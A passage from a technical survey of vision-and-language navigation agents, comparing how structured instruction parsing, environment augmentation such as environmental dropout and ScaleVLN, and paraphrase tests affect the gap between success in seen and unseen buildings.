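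The table compares SpC-NAV with its baselines under three kinds of training. The last pair of agents also trained on artificial instructions.

| Training | Agent | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As for the self-monitoring agent | Self-monitoring agent | 63 | 44 | 19 |
| As for the self-monitoring agent | SpC-NAV | 65 | 39 | 26 |
| As for EnvDrop | EnvDrop | 55 | 47 | 8 |
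| As for EnvDrop | SpC-NAV | 59 | 44 | 15 |
| As for EnvDrop, with artificial instructions | EnvDrop with BERT | 61 | 46 | 15 |
| As for EnvDrop, with artificial instructions | SpC-NAV | 65 | 45 | 20 |

SpC-NAV improved on its baseline only in seen buildings. It did worse in unseen ones in all three comparisons, so the gap between seen and unseen performance widened by 5 to 7 points. The last comparison is the fairest because both agents use BERT to represent words. In that comparison, the structure raised performance by 4 points in seen buildings and lowered it by 1 point in unseen ones.

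Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the object detector, which misses some landmarks in a new building. This hurts an agent that explicitly matches landmark phrases with detected objects. In one failure, the agent was told to go to the pottery, but the detector did not find it from the starting position, and the word "pottery" never occurs in the training set. The ablation is consistent with this explanation, since adding the similarity between landmarks and objects raised success from 62% to 65% in seen buildings but left it at 39% in unseen ones. However, the agent took shorter routes in both.

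These results fit the second meaning of word-level overfitting, in which the agent links a word to the objects of particular buildings. If the agent can match landmarks reliably only in familiar buildings, relying on landmarks more will widen the gap between its performance in familiar and unseen buildings.

### Networks shaped like the parse

Grid worlds remove the problem of visual appearance, so they are better suited to testing whether structure helps an agent combine familiar words. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN for this purpose. An agent in a 6 × 6 grid receives a command such as "pull a small green circle" and must produce exactly the right sequence of actions. The test sets contain combinations that never occur in the training set, which has more than 300,000 examples.

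Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, built a new network for each command by connecting small recurrent networks, one for each word, according to the command's parse. In "walk to a small yellow circle", the network for "circle" produces a map that highlights all the circles. Another word's network, such as the one for "yellow", takes this map and narrows it to the yellow circles. The network at the top of the parse uses the result to choose the next action. The same network for "yellow" is used in every command that contains the word, so it should also work with nouns it was never paired with in training.

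They tried a general-purpose dependency parser, a general-purpose constituency parser, and a semantic parser they derived from the grammar that generates gSCAN's commands. The table compares these with two models that have no parse, the original baseline of Ruis and colleagues and a later Transformer. The Transformer, from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), uses attention in both directions between the words and the grid. All figures are percentages of commands carried out exactly, rounded to whole numbers.

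| What is new in the test | Baseline | Dependency | Constituency | Semantic | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55 | 58 | 81 | 95 | 100 |
| A red square as the target | 24 | 64 | 40 | 68 | 99 |
| A target to the south-west | 0 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35 | 28 | 53 | 77 | 99 |
| Pushing a square of size 3, which takes two pushes per cell | 93 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
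| "Cautiously", after one training example | 0 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 23 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 22 |

The semantic parser helped the network most on tests that require finding the right object. Passing maps from word to word suits this task because each word narrows down the candidates. It helps much less when the actions are the difficult part. An agent may locate the south-western object and still fail to produce a combination of turns that it has never used.

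Adverbs pose a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues found that their Transformer reached the right object in 88% of the "while spinning" cases, but usually carried out the command in the wrong manner.

The general-purpose dependency parser was much less useful. It raised accuracy over the baseline by about 41 points on red squares but only 3 points on "yellow square", and it lowered accuracy on relative size and "while spinning". The semantic parser's results are therefore a poor guide to how much a parser could help with ordinary instructions, which don't come from a known grammar.

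The parse alone was not enough either. When Kuo and colleagues kept the semantic parse but let the word networks exchange general vectors instead of maps of the grid, accuracy fell to 50% on familiar combinations and 4% on "yellow square". A network may be unable to interpret a vector from a word it has never been combined with, whereas a map has the same meaning for every word network.

The Transformer's results show that most of these gains do not require a parse. But the parse-shaped network still did better than the original baseline on two tests. After ten examples of "cautiously", it followed 37% of new commands with that word, compared with 2% for the baseline. When both had trained on sequences of at most 15 actions, it completed 85% of the tasks that needed 17, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. Qiu and colleagues did not run the length test on their Transformer, which lost accuracy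 on most tests when trained on less than about 40% of the data.

Their own extension of gSCAN shows that more flexible attention can make generalisation worse. On commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle", the Transformer was right only 59% and 50% of the time in two tests with new relative positions. Without attention between words and grid, it scored 86% and 87%, although it did slightly worse on familiar relations. They suspect that the full model overfits to the relations in its training data.

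A parse can still improve a Transformer's accuracy on some commands. In Kamali and Kordjamshidi's tests on a harder successor to gSCAN, a constituency parse raised accuracy from 93.1% to 96.7% on commands that mention red squares. It did not help with commands that chain two relative clauses in a new way (27.3% without it, 27.0% with it). According to earlier work they cite, the training data do not contain enough information to learn that construction.

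A neural network can also be used for parsing alone. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023), GPT-3 turns each gSCAN command into logical facts, and a logic program plans the actions. The paper traces the failures to 17 commands in which GPT-3 wrote an adverb in the wrong format or left out the last word. Every correct parse led to a correct plan. But the planner also needs an exact list of all objects and their positions, which a robot in a new house does not have.

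### Recipes in temporal logic

Text games are a middle case, because the agent has to explore but doesn't have to recognise anything in pictures. *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games* (Tuli, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied cooking games in which the agent must find a cookbook, read the recipe, prepare the ingredients and eat the meal. They tested GATA, a leading agent that stores what it learns about the game in a graph.

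GATA scored about the same with the instructions removed from its training and test games. One reason is that it rarely read them, opening the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games. Forcing it to read the cookbook at the start did not help, so it evidently could not use the recipe.

Tuli and colleagues then gave the agent its instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and" and "not", it has these operators:

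- NEXT $p$: $p$ is true at the next step.
- EVENTUALLY $p$: $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- ALWAYS $p$: $p$ is true at every step from now on.
- $p$ UNTIL $q$: $q$ becomes true at some point, and $p$ is true at every step before that.

Suppose the recipe is to chop a red potato, fry it and prepare the meal. The agent receives

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{EVENTUALLY has-potato}\;\wedge\;\text{EVENTUALLY potato-chopped}\;\wedge\;\text{EVENTUALLY potato-fried}\\&\wedge\;\text{EVENTUALLY has-meal}\;\wedge\;\text{EVENTUALLY meal-eaten}\end{aligned}$$

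where $\wedge$ means "and". This formula doesn't fix the order of the steps. To require chopping before frying, one could add "(not potato-fried) UNTIL potato-chopped", but Tuli and colleagues left the order to the rules of the game.

After each action, a procedure called progression removes the goals the agent has achieved, so the agent always has a list of what is left to do. Once it picks up the potato, "EVENTUALLY has-potato" becomes true and disappears, and the other four goals remain. The agent also receives an extra reward of 1 for completing a formula and a penalty of 1 for violating one. The first formula is "NEXT cookbook-examined", so the agent is penalised if it does anything else first.

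With these additions, the agent did about as well in games with an extra preparation step as in simpler ones, while the other agents did much worse in the harder games. It also finished more of what it started. In the harder games, its success rate was about 82% of its share of the available points, compared with about 60% for GATA, even after Tuli and colleagues had fixed errors in GATA's code. When they kept the formulas but removed progression, the agent did worse than the baselines, so the benefit depends on keeping the list up to date. In games with several rooms, the full agent's lead over GATA was smaller because both often failed to find the kitchen. All test games were new, so there is no score on seen games from which to compute a gap.

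### Labelling phrases by their role in navigation

Wanchoo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue in *NAVCON* that earlier parse-based agents combine a noisy parser with hand-written rules, which makes it hard to reproduce the results or tell which parts of the instruction help. They instead labelled phrases with four navigation concepts inspired by research on how brains represent space: situating yourself, moving along a path, changing direction and changing region.

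A parser found 348 verbs that head a phrase in 30,815 English instructions from Room-to-Room and Room-across-Room. People selected the 81 verbs that concern navigation and assigned each to one concept. A program then labelled 236,316 phrases by verb. Human judges found about 96% of the labels correct in a sample of 300, so a short list of verbs can replace a lot of manual annotation.

However, the labels may add little to the words themselves. "Turn" heads 51,768 of the 51,798 phrases in the class for changing direction, so that label is nearly a synonym for one verb. Wanchoo and colleagues evaluated their labels with human judges, a trained classifier and GPT-4o rather than with a navigation agent, so it is unclear whether the labels would raise success in either seen or unseen buildings.

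### Tracking what remains to be done

Two papers from October 2026 revisit the idea behind sub-instructions, that an agent should focus on the part of the instruction it has not yet carried out. Earlier agents, such as the self-monitoring agent, estimated their progress from the distance to the goal. Distance can be misleading because one short phrase may cover a long corridor while several phrases describe a single room.

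Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress*, compare the words of the instruction with the route so far, and weaken those that seem to describe it. One part of their agent, VLN-AIEP, computes

$$s_i=\min\Big(1,\sum_j A_{ij}\Big),\qquad \tilde u_i=(1-s_i)\,u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention between that word and element $j$ of the route. If "left" has received a total of 0.9 from the route so far, its vector shrinks to a tenth of its size. A second part subtracts the matching content directly. The agent then compares possible next moves only with what is left of the instruction. It needs no labels for progress, since a wrong estimate tends to lead to wrong moves, which ordinary training already penalises.

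Its closest baseline is PRET, an agent from 2024 that compares whole routes with the whole instruction.

| Data | Agent | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room | PRET | 78 | 74 | 4 |
| Room-to-Room | VLN-AIEP | 81 | 77 | 4 |
| Room-across-Room | PRET | 79.3 | 72.8 | 6.5 |
| Room-across-Room | VLN-AIEP | 85.9 | 74.5 | 11.4 |

The agent improved equally in seen and unseen buildings on Room-to-Room, but most of its gain on Room-across-Room was in seen buildings. Some of the improvement comes from landmarks, which VLN-AIEP finds with a pretrained detector, rather than from tracking progress. In unseen Room-to-Room buildings, progress tracking alone added between 1.1 and 2.3 points, depending on what other route information the agent had, and adding the landmarks to the full agent added 2.4 points. Progress tracking also made the agent more robust to mistakes.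 When Huang and colleagues forced it to take some wrong moves, success fell by 0.9 points with tracking and by 1.9 without it.

*GuidedNav* (2026) instead trains a large vision-language model to attend to the right part of the instruction, which ordinary training may not teach. In the paper's example, an agent has to walk up to a yellow chair, pass a dining table and go into a room. Moving forward may be correct at every stage, so the correct action does not show which phrase matters. The paper argues that a model can then overfit to whatever happens to predict the training actions.

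GuidedNav therefore adds a penalty of

$$-c_t\log\sum_{i\in S_t}\alpha_i$$

where $S_t$ is the set of words in the current step, $\alpha_i$ is the model's attention to word $i$ just before it acts, and $c_t$ keeps long steps from dominating. With $c_t=1$, the penalty is 1.61 if 20% of the attention falls on the right words and 0.22 if 80% does. A similar penalty directs attention to the landmarks in the image, and a third trains the model to represent the three-dimensional layout. The labels are necessary only during training. For Room-to-Room, the word labels come from the sub-instructions that annotators had matched with routes in 2020.

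| Version | Success in unseen buildings (%) | SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 56.1 |
| With the current step | 62.9 | 55.2 |
| With landmarks | 62.6 | 55.8 |
| With spatial layout | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| With all three | 65.4 | 59.1 |

On the continuous version of Room-to-Room, teaching the model which step is current raised success by 3.6 points but made its routes slightly less efficient. The base model had the same amount of final training on the same routes, so extra training does not explain the difference. The base model gave a word from the current step more attention than a word from another step only 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 76.1% in *GuidedNav*. The paper gives no results for seen buildings, so the model may have improved just as much there.

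### Structure, supervision or capacity?

Each method needs some way of obtaining the structure, and most also change what the agent learns from.

| Method | Source of the structure | Added supervision or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-instructions | Dependency parser and hand-written rules | Human labels linking each part to the route |
| Spatial configurations | Dependency parser, rules and a list of 241 verb phrases | Pretrained object detector |
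| Parse-shaped networks | General parsers, or gSCAN's own grammar | Pairs of opposites, such as "small" and "large" |
| Temporal logic | Translator written for the game's fixed wording | Rewards for completed instructions |
| NAVCON | Parser and a human-checked list of 81 verbs | None for an agent so far |
| VLN-AIEP | Learned during navigation training | Pretrained object detector |
| GuidedNav | Human labels and pretrained models | Labels for the current step and its landmarks |

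Parser errors are a serious problem for the rule-based methods. In a check of 200 instructions, Zhang and colleagues' parser extracted 85% of spatial configurations correctly, but only 77% of landmarks and 73% of motion and spatial indicators. It treated "a left" in "make a left" as a landmark. It also split "stop once you pass the counter" into "stop" followed by "you pass the counter", which reverses the order of the actions. Adding rules can fix such errors once someone has noticed them.

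Hong and colleagues' rules matched human judgement more closely, with a BLEU-4 overlap of 0.84 on 300 hand-split examples. Matching each part with the route took more work than splitting the instructions, and may also have been the more useful addition. SpC-NAV splits instructions in a similar way but doesn't use labels that match the parts to the route. In unseen buildings, it succeeded in 39% of episodes with the self-monitoring agent's training and 44% with EnvDrop's, while the sub-instruction agents succeeded in 42% and 47%. The two designs differ in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that the labels help.

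GuidedNav provides better evidence that supervision helps. Its penalty for attending to the wrong words adds no attention layers, so extra capacity cannot explain the 3.6-point gain the penalty produces. But the labels mark both where a step begins and ends in the sentence and when the agent should carry it out. Training the same model on instructions cut into equal lengths, and matched to the route just as carefully, could separate the two. If that version did as well in unseen buildings, the benefit would come mainly from the timing rather than the linguistic boundaries.

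## Have more training environments and larger models closed the gap?

On Room-to-Room, training in more buildings has nearly closed the gap. In 2023, an agent trained in hundreds of additional buildings succeeded in 80.0% of validation episodes in seen buildings and 79.1% in unseen ones. Earlier methods tried to create variety from the original 61 training buildings. Most of them raised success in unseen buildings, but by no more than in seen ones. It is mostly unknown whether the large pretrained agents of 2026 still have a gap, because their developers tend to report results only for unseen buildings.

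### Imitating a new building

The EnvDrop agent is named after environmental dropout, a method Tan and colleagues invented to imitate new buildings. It builds on back-translation, in which a second model, the speaker, writes instructions for extra training routes. Back-translation adds routes and instructions, but the images still come from the same 61 buildings.

Environmental dropout therefore alters what the agent sees. Before the speaker and the agent receive the 2,048 ResNet numbers, or channels, for a view, the method sets a random selection of them to zero:

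$$f'_v=f_v\odot\xi,\qquad \xi_e=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-p} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_v$ is the feature vector of view $v$, and $\xi_e$ is the entry of the mask $\xi$ for channel $e$. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the average size of the features the same. Every view in the building gets the same mask, and the direction features are left unchanged. The altered building therefore keeps its floor plan but looks different.

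Ordinary dropout would draw a new mask for each image, which doesn't produce a different building. Tan and colleagues give the example of a chair that disappears from one view but is still visible in the overlapping view beside it, or reappears at the next viewpoint. If $p$ is 0.5 and each view has its own mask, a channel has a $0.5^{36}$ chance, or about 1 in 69 billion, of vanishing from all 36 views around the agent. With a shared mask the chance is one half, and the channel is then missing from the entire building. If the missing channels register dark wood, an agent that has linked "stairs" to dark wood has to find the stairs by their steps. In practice a channel rarely corresponds to one material or object, so the method removes visual patterns rather than whole objects.

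| Training | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 55.3 | 46.5 | 8.8 |
| With back-translation | 58.1 | 48.2 | 9.9 |
| With back-translation and separate masks for each image | 58.4 | 48.4 | 10.0 |
| With environmental dropout, different masks for speaker and agent | 57.3 | 49.0 | 8.3 |
| With environmental dropout, same mask for both | 62.1 | 52.2 | 9.9 |

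Using separate masks for each image had almost no effect. Environmental dropout added 4.0 points to back-translation in both unseen and seen buildings. It clearly made the agent better, but these results don't suggest that it removed a weakness specific to new buildings. Most of the benefit disappeared when the speaker described a building altered differently from the one the agent saw, perhaps because the instruction could then mention things the agent couldn't recognise.

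Tan and colleagues also tested how much familiarity with a building helps. They had the speaker describe routes in the 11 validation-unseen buildings and trained the agent on those descriptions. Success there rose from 52.2% to 64.5%, although the agent had received no human instructions for these buildings. In the original training buildings it fell from 62.1% to 54.7%, so the gap reversed. The 11 buildings are therefore probably not harder in themselves. A household robot could explore a home in the same way before its owner gives it any instructions.

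More human instructions for the same buildings would probably have helped less than more buildings. Tan and colleagues extrapolated from smaller training sets and predicted a success rate of only about 52% if people described all of the roughly 190,000 shortest routes in the training buildings. Success grew faster when they added buildings.

### Mixing buildings and matching views

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Language Navigation with Random Environmental Mixup*, made new buildings by joining halves of old ones. In each of two buildings, their method finds a link between two viewpoints that lies on many shortest routes, usually a doorway or corridor. It cuts both links and reconnects the ends crosswise, so that a route can begin in one building and continue in the other. At the joins, it replaces 3 of the 12 horizontal views with views from the other building and adjusts the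 positions of the viewpoints, so that directions such as "turn left" remain correct. It also joins the matching parts of two instructions. From the 61 training buildings, the researchers made 116 mixed ones with 7,022 instructions.

In *CLEAR*, Li and colleagues changed the features instead of the buildings. For each training instruction, they looked for the most similar other instruction whose route has the same length. Two routes that both end at a wash basin, for example, may form a pair. They kept pairs of views in which an object detector found at least one object of the same kind, and trained a small network to give paired views similar features. The loss for view $k$ is

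$$-\log\frac{\exp(\beta_{kk}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta_{kj}/\tau)}$$

where $\beta_{kk}$ is the cosine similarity between the view and its partner, $\beta_{kj}$ is its similarity to candidate $j$ in the same training batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. With $\tau=0.5$, a partner at similarity 0.8 and one other candidate at 0.3, the loss is about 0.31. If both candidates are equally similar, it is 0.69. The network can lower the loss by representing what two wash basins have in common and ignoring the tiles around them.

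The table shows success before and after each change. The first three rows are for Room-to-Room and the last is for Room-across-Room.

| Change | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed buildings, EnvDrop without generated instructions | 53.8 → 58.2 | 46.2 → 48.6 | 7.6 → 9.6 |
| Mixed buildings, EnvDrop | 64.4 → 70.1 | 51.1 → 53.8 | 13.3 → 16.3 |
| Mixed buildings, Recurrent VLN-BERT | 70.7 → 75.4 | 61.4 → 63.6 | 9.3 → 11.8 |
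| CLEAR's visual features | 38.4 → 34.1 | 35.1 → 35.6 | 3.3 → −1.5 |

Training on mixed buildings improved all three agents but widened the gap for each, even though Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that their method reduces it. The gap also widened for all three on Room-for-Room. This is probably because a mixed building has a new layout but no new rooms. The agent gets more practice with the furniture and doors of the training houses, which helps most in those same houses.

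CLEAR closed the gap mainly by lowering success in seen buildings, but the path score nDTW held at 52.7% there and rose from 51.1% to 53.7% in unseen buildings. In seen buildings, the agent therefore followed routes as closely as before but reached the goal less often. When Li and colleagues combined CLEAR's features with additional training of the language encoder, success in unseen buildings reached 40.4%, but they give no score in seen buildings for that version.

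### Adding real buildings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, added 1,291 scanned buildings to the training data. Of these, 800 came from a collection called HM3D and 491 from an older one called Gibson. Together they have about 7.5 times the floor area of the Room-to-Room training buildings. The resulting dataset, ScaleVLN, took four steps to make:

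1. A program placed viewpoints in the open space of each building and linked those between which a robot could move.
2. An image generator repaired the pictures, which often had holes and distortions because the simulator renders them from a 3D scan.
3. The program collected the shortest routes with three to five viewpoints between start and goal.
4. The speaker from EnvDrop wrote an instruction for each route, about 4.9 million in total.

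The researchers trained DUET, the agent that maps each building as it goes, in two stages. In pretraining, it guessed missing words in instructions and predicted single moves. In fine-tuning, it navigated complete routes. The table shows the results when either stage also included generated instructions for routes in the old training buildings or in the 800 HM3D buildings. Both stages always included the human instructions.

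| Added in pretraining | Added in fine-tuning | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 69.83 | 65.26 | 4.57 |
| Old buildings | Nothing | 76.89 | 72.92 | 3.97 |
| New buildings | Nothing | 75.02 | 74.96 | 0.06 |
| Both | Nothing | 79.24 | 76.59 | 2.65 |
| Both | Old buildings | 80.51 | 75.78 | 4.73 |
| Both | New buildings | 80.02 | 79.10 | 0.92 |
| Both | Both | 80.71 | 77.10 | 3.61 |

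In the last three rows, success in seen buildings is nearly constant, while success in unseen ones varies by more than 3 points. The gap was smallest when the agent kept practising in new buildings and did no extra routes in the old ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra routes in the old buildings make the agent overfit to those buildings. Unlike with CLEAR, the gap closed here because the agent improved in unseen buildings.

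However, DUET's gap between seen and unseen environments was only about 4 points before any extra training buildings were added. The Speaker-Follower agent of 2018 had a gap of 30.9 points, so most of the narrowing since then came from other changes. DUET differs from the older agent in many ways, including its use of CLIP image features, and the published results do not show how much each difference contributed.

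The figure of 0.92 points is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 3 points if the within-building correlation is 0.05, the illustrative value used earlier. The comparison between training methods is more reliable because every version attempted the same episodes in the same buildings.

With a larger image encoder and edited pictures from EnvEdit, the best version succeeded in 81% of episodes in both seen and unseen validation buildings and 80% on the test set, where people succeed in 86%. It came within 3 metres of the goal at some point in 86% of test episodes, so in about 6% it found the right place but failed to stop there.

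### Buildings, images or wording?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of buildings and the amount of data in pretraining to separate their effects, then fine-tuned on the human instructions alone.

| Added buildings | Generated instructions | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.89 | 72.92 | 3.97 |
| 200 | 700,000 | 82.66 | 74.84 | 7.82 |
| 400 | 700,000 | 82.96 | 75.22 | 7.74 |
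| 800 | 700,000 | 83.35 | 76.25 | 7.10 |
| 800 | 1,400,000 | 80.71 | 76.01 | 4.70 |
| 800 | 2,890,000 | 79.24 | 76.59 | 2.65 |

Training on four times as many buildings with the same number of instructions raised success in unseen buildings by 1.4 points, while about four times as many instructions for the same buildings raised it by only 0.3. This supports the researchers' conclusion that variety matters more than quantity. But the first 200 buildings nearly doubled the gap, because they raised success even more in seen buildings than in unseen ones. The gap later narrowed mostly because seen success fell by 4.1 points as the number of instructions grew, so the gap alone exaggerates the benefit of the extra instructions.

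Additional buildings improve success in unseen environments only if the data made from them are good enough. With navigation graphs from an earlier method, in which 29% of the links passed through obstacles, adding the 800 HM3D buildings raised seen success from 76.9% to 84.4% but left unseen success at about 73%. With the new graphs, unseen success rose to 76.0%, and repairing the HM3D images added 0.6 points. The Gibson scans are lower quality, and adding them without repair lowered unseen success from 76.6% to 76.3%. Adding them after repair raised it to 78.1%.

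The generated instructions contain little new language. The speaker learned to write from the Room-to-Room training instructions, so it describes 1,291 new buildings in the style of the old ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-2, a larger language model, success in unseen buildings was 0.8 points lower. They consider both models' instructions low in quality. The agent evidently did not need new phrasing to do better in new buildings, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar wording explained almost none of the gap.

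These results also fit the idea that agents link words to the objects of particular buildings. Every added house pairs the word "stairs" with another staircase, so linking the word to dark wood helps less in training. But each added house also has a new floor plan, and the experiments never changed the appearance of buildings while keeping their layouts the same. The improvement could therefore come partly from agents relying less on habitual routes.

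### Where agents stand in late 2026

Progress on the original, graph-based version of Room-to-Room has slowed as scores approach human performance. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, added reinforcement learning to the agent trained on ScaleVLN. Their method, NavGRPO, tries eight routes for each instruction and reinforces those that do better than average. This raised success in unseen validation buildings from 79% to 82%, and on the test set from 77% to 79%, without any new training buildings. The highest test score in the survey by Wang and colleagues is 85%, for the agent SRDF. Its developers repeatedly generate instructions, have a navigation agent check their quality, and retrain on the results.

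Success rates are much lower in continuous space, where the agent has no graph of viewpoints to choose from. The table includes only agents that get all their information about the goal from the instruction. A dash means that the comparisons include no result for seen environments.

| Agent | Room-to-Room version | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with ScaleVLN, best version (2023) | Graph | 81 | 81 |
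| NavGRPO (2026) | Graph | – | 82 |
| VLN-AIEP (2026) | Graph | 81 | 77 |
| NaVid (2024) | Continuous | – | 37.4 |
| StreamVLN (2025) | Continuous | – | 56.9 |
| JanusVLN (2026) | Continuous | – | 60.5 |
| GuidedNav (2026) | Continuous | – | 65.4 |
| AgentVLN, with a depth camera (2026) | Continuous | – | 67.2 |

The main comparisons in Li and colleagues' paper, in *GuidedNav*, and in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* leave out seen buildings, so they can't show why an agent fails. For an agent that succeeds in 65% of unseen episodes, a success rate of 67% in seen ones would mean it needs to get better at the task in general, while 90% would mean it has overfitted to its training buildings. VLN-AIEP, one of the few recent agents with both scores, has a gap of 4 points on Room-to-Room and 11.4 on Room-across-Room, so the gap has not disappeared everywhere.

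Larger models have not consistently done better. In the ScaleVLN experiments, success in unseen environments was between 78.1% and 78.2% with all three sizes of CLIP image encoder, although the agent took more direct routes with the largest. Among agents that use a depth camera in continuous environments, AgentVLN has 3 billion parameters and succeeds in 67.2% of episodes, while InternVLA-N1 has 8 billion and succeeds in 58.2%. These two agents differ in much more than size, so the comparison does not rule out that a larger version of the same agent would do better.

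The amount of extra training data is also a poor predictor of success. GuidedNav, which trains the model to attend to the current step of the instruction, used about 3.8 million samples beyond the standard navigation data. The camera-only version of InternVLA-N1 used 51.2 million and succeeded in 55.4% of episodes. More data does seem to help within a single design. JanusVLN succeeded in 52.8% of episodes without additional data and 60.5% with 10.7 million additional samples. But sample counts do not show how many different buildings the samples come from, which mattered more in the ScaleVLN experiments.

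### What still limits these agents

*What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, by Wang and colleagues, argues that larger models and datasets now bring diminishing returns, and that unstable images and vague instructions are more important problems. In their tests, changes in lighting or camera height typically lowered scores by around 10%. Motion blur lowered them much more, cutting JanusVLN's SPL, which rewards both success and short routes, from 56.8% to 4.2%. The tests already used unseen buildings, so an agent that can navigate a new house in the simulator can still fail when its camera shakes.

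Instructions that leave the stopping point unclear, like those that leave the route unclear, were more common in failed episodes than in successful ones. However much an agent trains in other buildings, it cannot know which of two identical doorways the speaker meant.

Their own agent, StereoNav, avoids much of this problem because it is given the approximate or exact location of the goal. The location is marked with a red point in the camera image, or with a cue at the edge if the goal is out of view. StereoNav succeeded in 81.1% of unseen episodes on continuous Room-to-Room, far more than the agents in the table. In a smaller test of a simple one-camera version, adding the mark raised success from 34.4% to 52.3%. The 81.1% is therefore not comparable with the success rate of an agent that has to work out the goal from words. It is also weak evidence about word-level overfitting, since an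 agent can follow a red point while ignoring a word such as "piano".

The researchers also tested agents on a humanoid robot in an office, a gym, a lobby and outdoors, with 60 attempts per agent. StreamVLN succeeded in 24.3% of attempts on average, compared with 56.9% in unseen simulated buildings, and JanusVLN succeeded in about 13%. StereoNav, again with its location cue, reached 60.6%. The real tests were stricter because the robot had to stop within 1.5 metres of the goal, half the usual distance. But most of the agents without the cue failed on nearly all the complex instructions, which suggests that the stricter threshold explains only part of the drop. *GuidedNav* also shows its agent guiding a humanoid robot without real-world fine-tuning, but it gives examples rather than a success rate.

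### Robots in real homes

Robot developers can also collect training data in real homes instead of scans. In 2025, Physical Intelligence trained versions of its vision-language-action model π0.5 on data from different numbers of homes, up to about 100, and tested them on household tasks such as putting dishes in a sink. Performance in new environments generally rose with the number of training homes. The version trained on the most homes performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test environments themselves.

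This measures the gap better than the Room-to-Room splits do. Both models attempt the same tasks in the same rooms, so a difference in difficulty between seen and unseen environments cannot affect the result. Tan and colleagues' experiment in the 11 validation buildings had the same advantage. The number of homes is not directly comparable with the 800 or 1,291 scans in ScaleVLN, because π0.5 was also trained on data from other robots and the web, and it handles objects rather than following long routes.

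A model that does well in new homes can still have habits tied to single words, as π0.5 did in the simulated tabletop tests described earlier. Training in more homes would weaken such a habit only if the objects' positions relative to the robot varied.

### Does a closed gap carry over to other buildings?

ScaleVLN's result shows that an agent can do as well in 11 held-out Matterport3D buildings as in the 61 training ones. But all 72 come from the same collection of mostly tidy, expensive houses, photographed with the same kind of camera. The added training data also resembles that collection, because the Habitat-Matterport 3D (HM3D) buildings were scanned with the same company's system, and the image generator that repaired the new pictures was trained on Matterport3D photographs. This similarity makes the pictures more useful for this benchmark, but possibly less useful for a house filmed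 with a cheap robot camera.

The Gibson buildings provide some evidence that this similarity matters. They helped in pretraining, but adding them to fine-tuning had no noticeable effect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Gibson data differing more from the Matterport buildings. If an agent gains less from training on buildings unlike the test set, it may also do worse when the test set is unlike its training buildings.

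Changing the task in the same buildings also lowers success. On REVERIE, a benchmark whose instructions describe a distant object instead of the route, DUET with ScaleVLN succeeded in 57.0% of unseen episodes. This was 10 points more than DUET without the new data, so the added buildings also help with other kinds of instructions. On continuous Room-to-Room, an agent trained with the ScaleVLN data reached 55%. Both results show that equal seen and unseen scores on Room-to-Room don't imply reliable navigation in a new house, though neither result measures the seen-unseen gap.

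Tests in buildings other than homes are rarer. On General Scene Adaptation, DUET scored 10 points lower in these buildings than in homes. The agent trained on ScaleVLN had already seen many of the benchmark's evaluation buildings during training. As training collections grow, researchers will find it harder to be sure that a building is unseen. A convincing test would use newly scanned buildings of several kinds and compare the agent with a copy that had also trained in them.

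## Do current robot and language-model agents depend on familiar wording?

Most navigation tests keep the style of the instructions and change the building, whereas studies of robot arms and language-model agents often keep the scene and change the words. These studies show that many such agents depend on familiar wording. Training on reworded instructions can largely remove that dependence, at least in simulation. Getting an agent to carry out an instruction with a new meaning in a scene it already knows has proved harder.

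### Why a paraphrase test is not enough

In a paraphrase test, researchers reword the instruction without changing its meaning, so the agent should behave as before. In a changed-meaning test, they keep the scene but ask for a different task, so the agent should behave differently. Suppose a robot arm has been trained on "put the bowl on the plate" in a scene that also contains a stove.

| Agent | "Set the bowl down on the plate" | "Put the bowl on the stove" |
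|---|---|---|
| Understands the instruction | Bowl on the plate | Bowl on the stove |
| Ignores the instruction | Bowl on the plate | Bowl on the plate |
| Knows only the training sentence | May fail | May fail |

An agent that ignores its instructions can pass a paraphrase test as easily as one that understands them, so a test with no instruction is needed to tell the two apart. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks for one or two robot arms, paraphrasing the instruction changed the success of the robot model ACT on one-armed tasks by only −0.28% on average, compared with −19.16% for π0.5. ACT's result seems to have changed so little because the model ignores its instructions, which is the paper's explanation. π0.5 does use its instructions but depends on familiar wording. On two-armed tasks, it lost 63.6% of its normal success when the instruction was paraphrased, nearly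 as much as the 72.2% it lost with no instruction.

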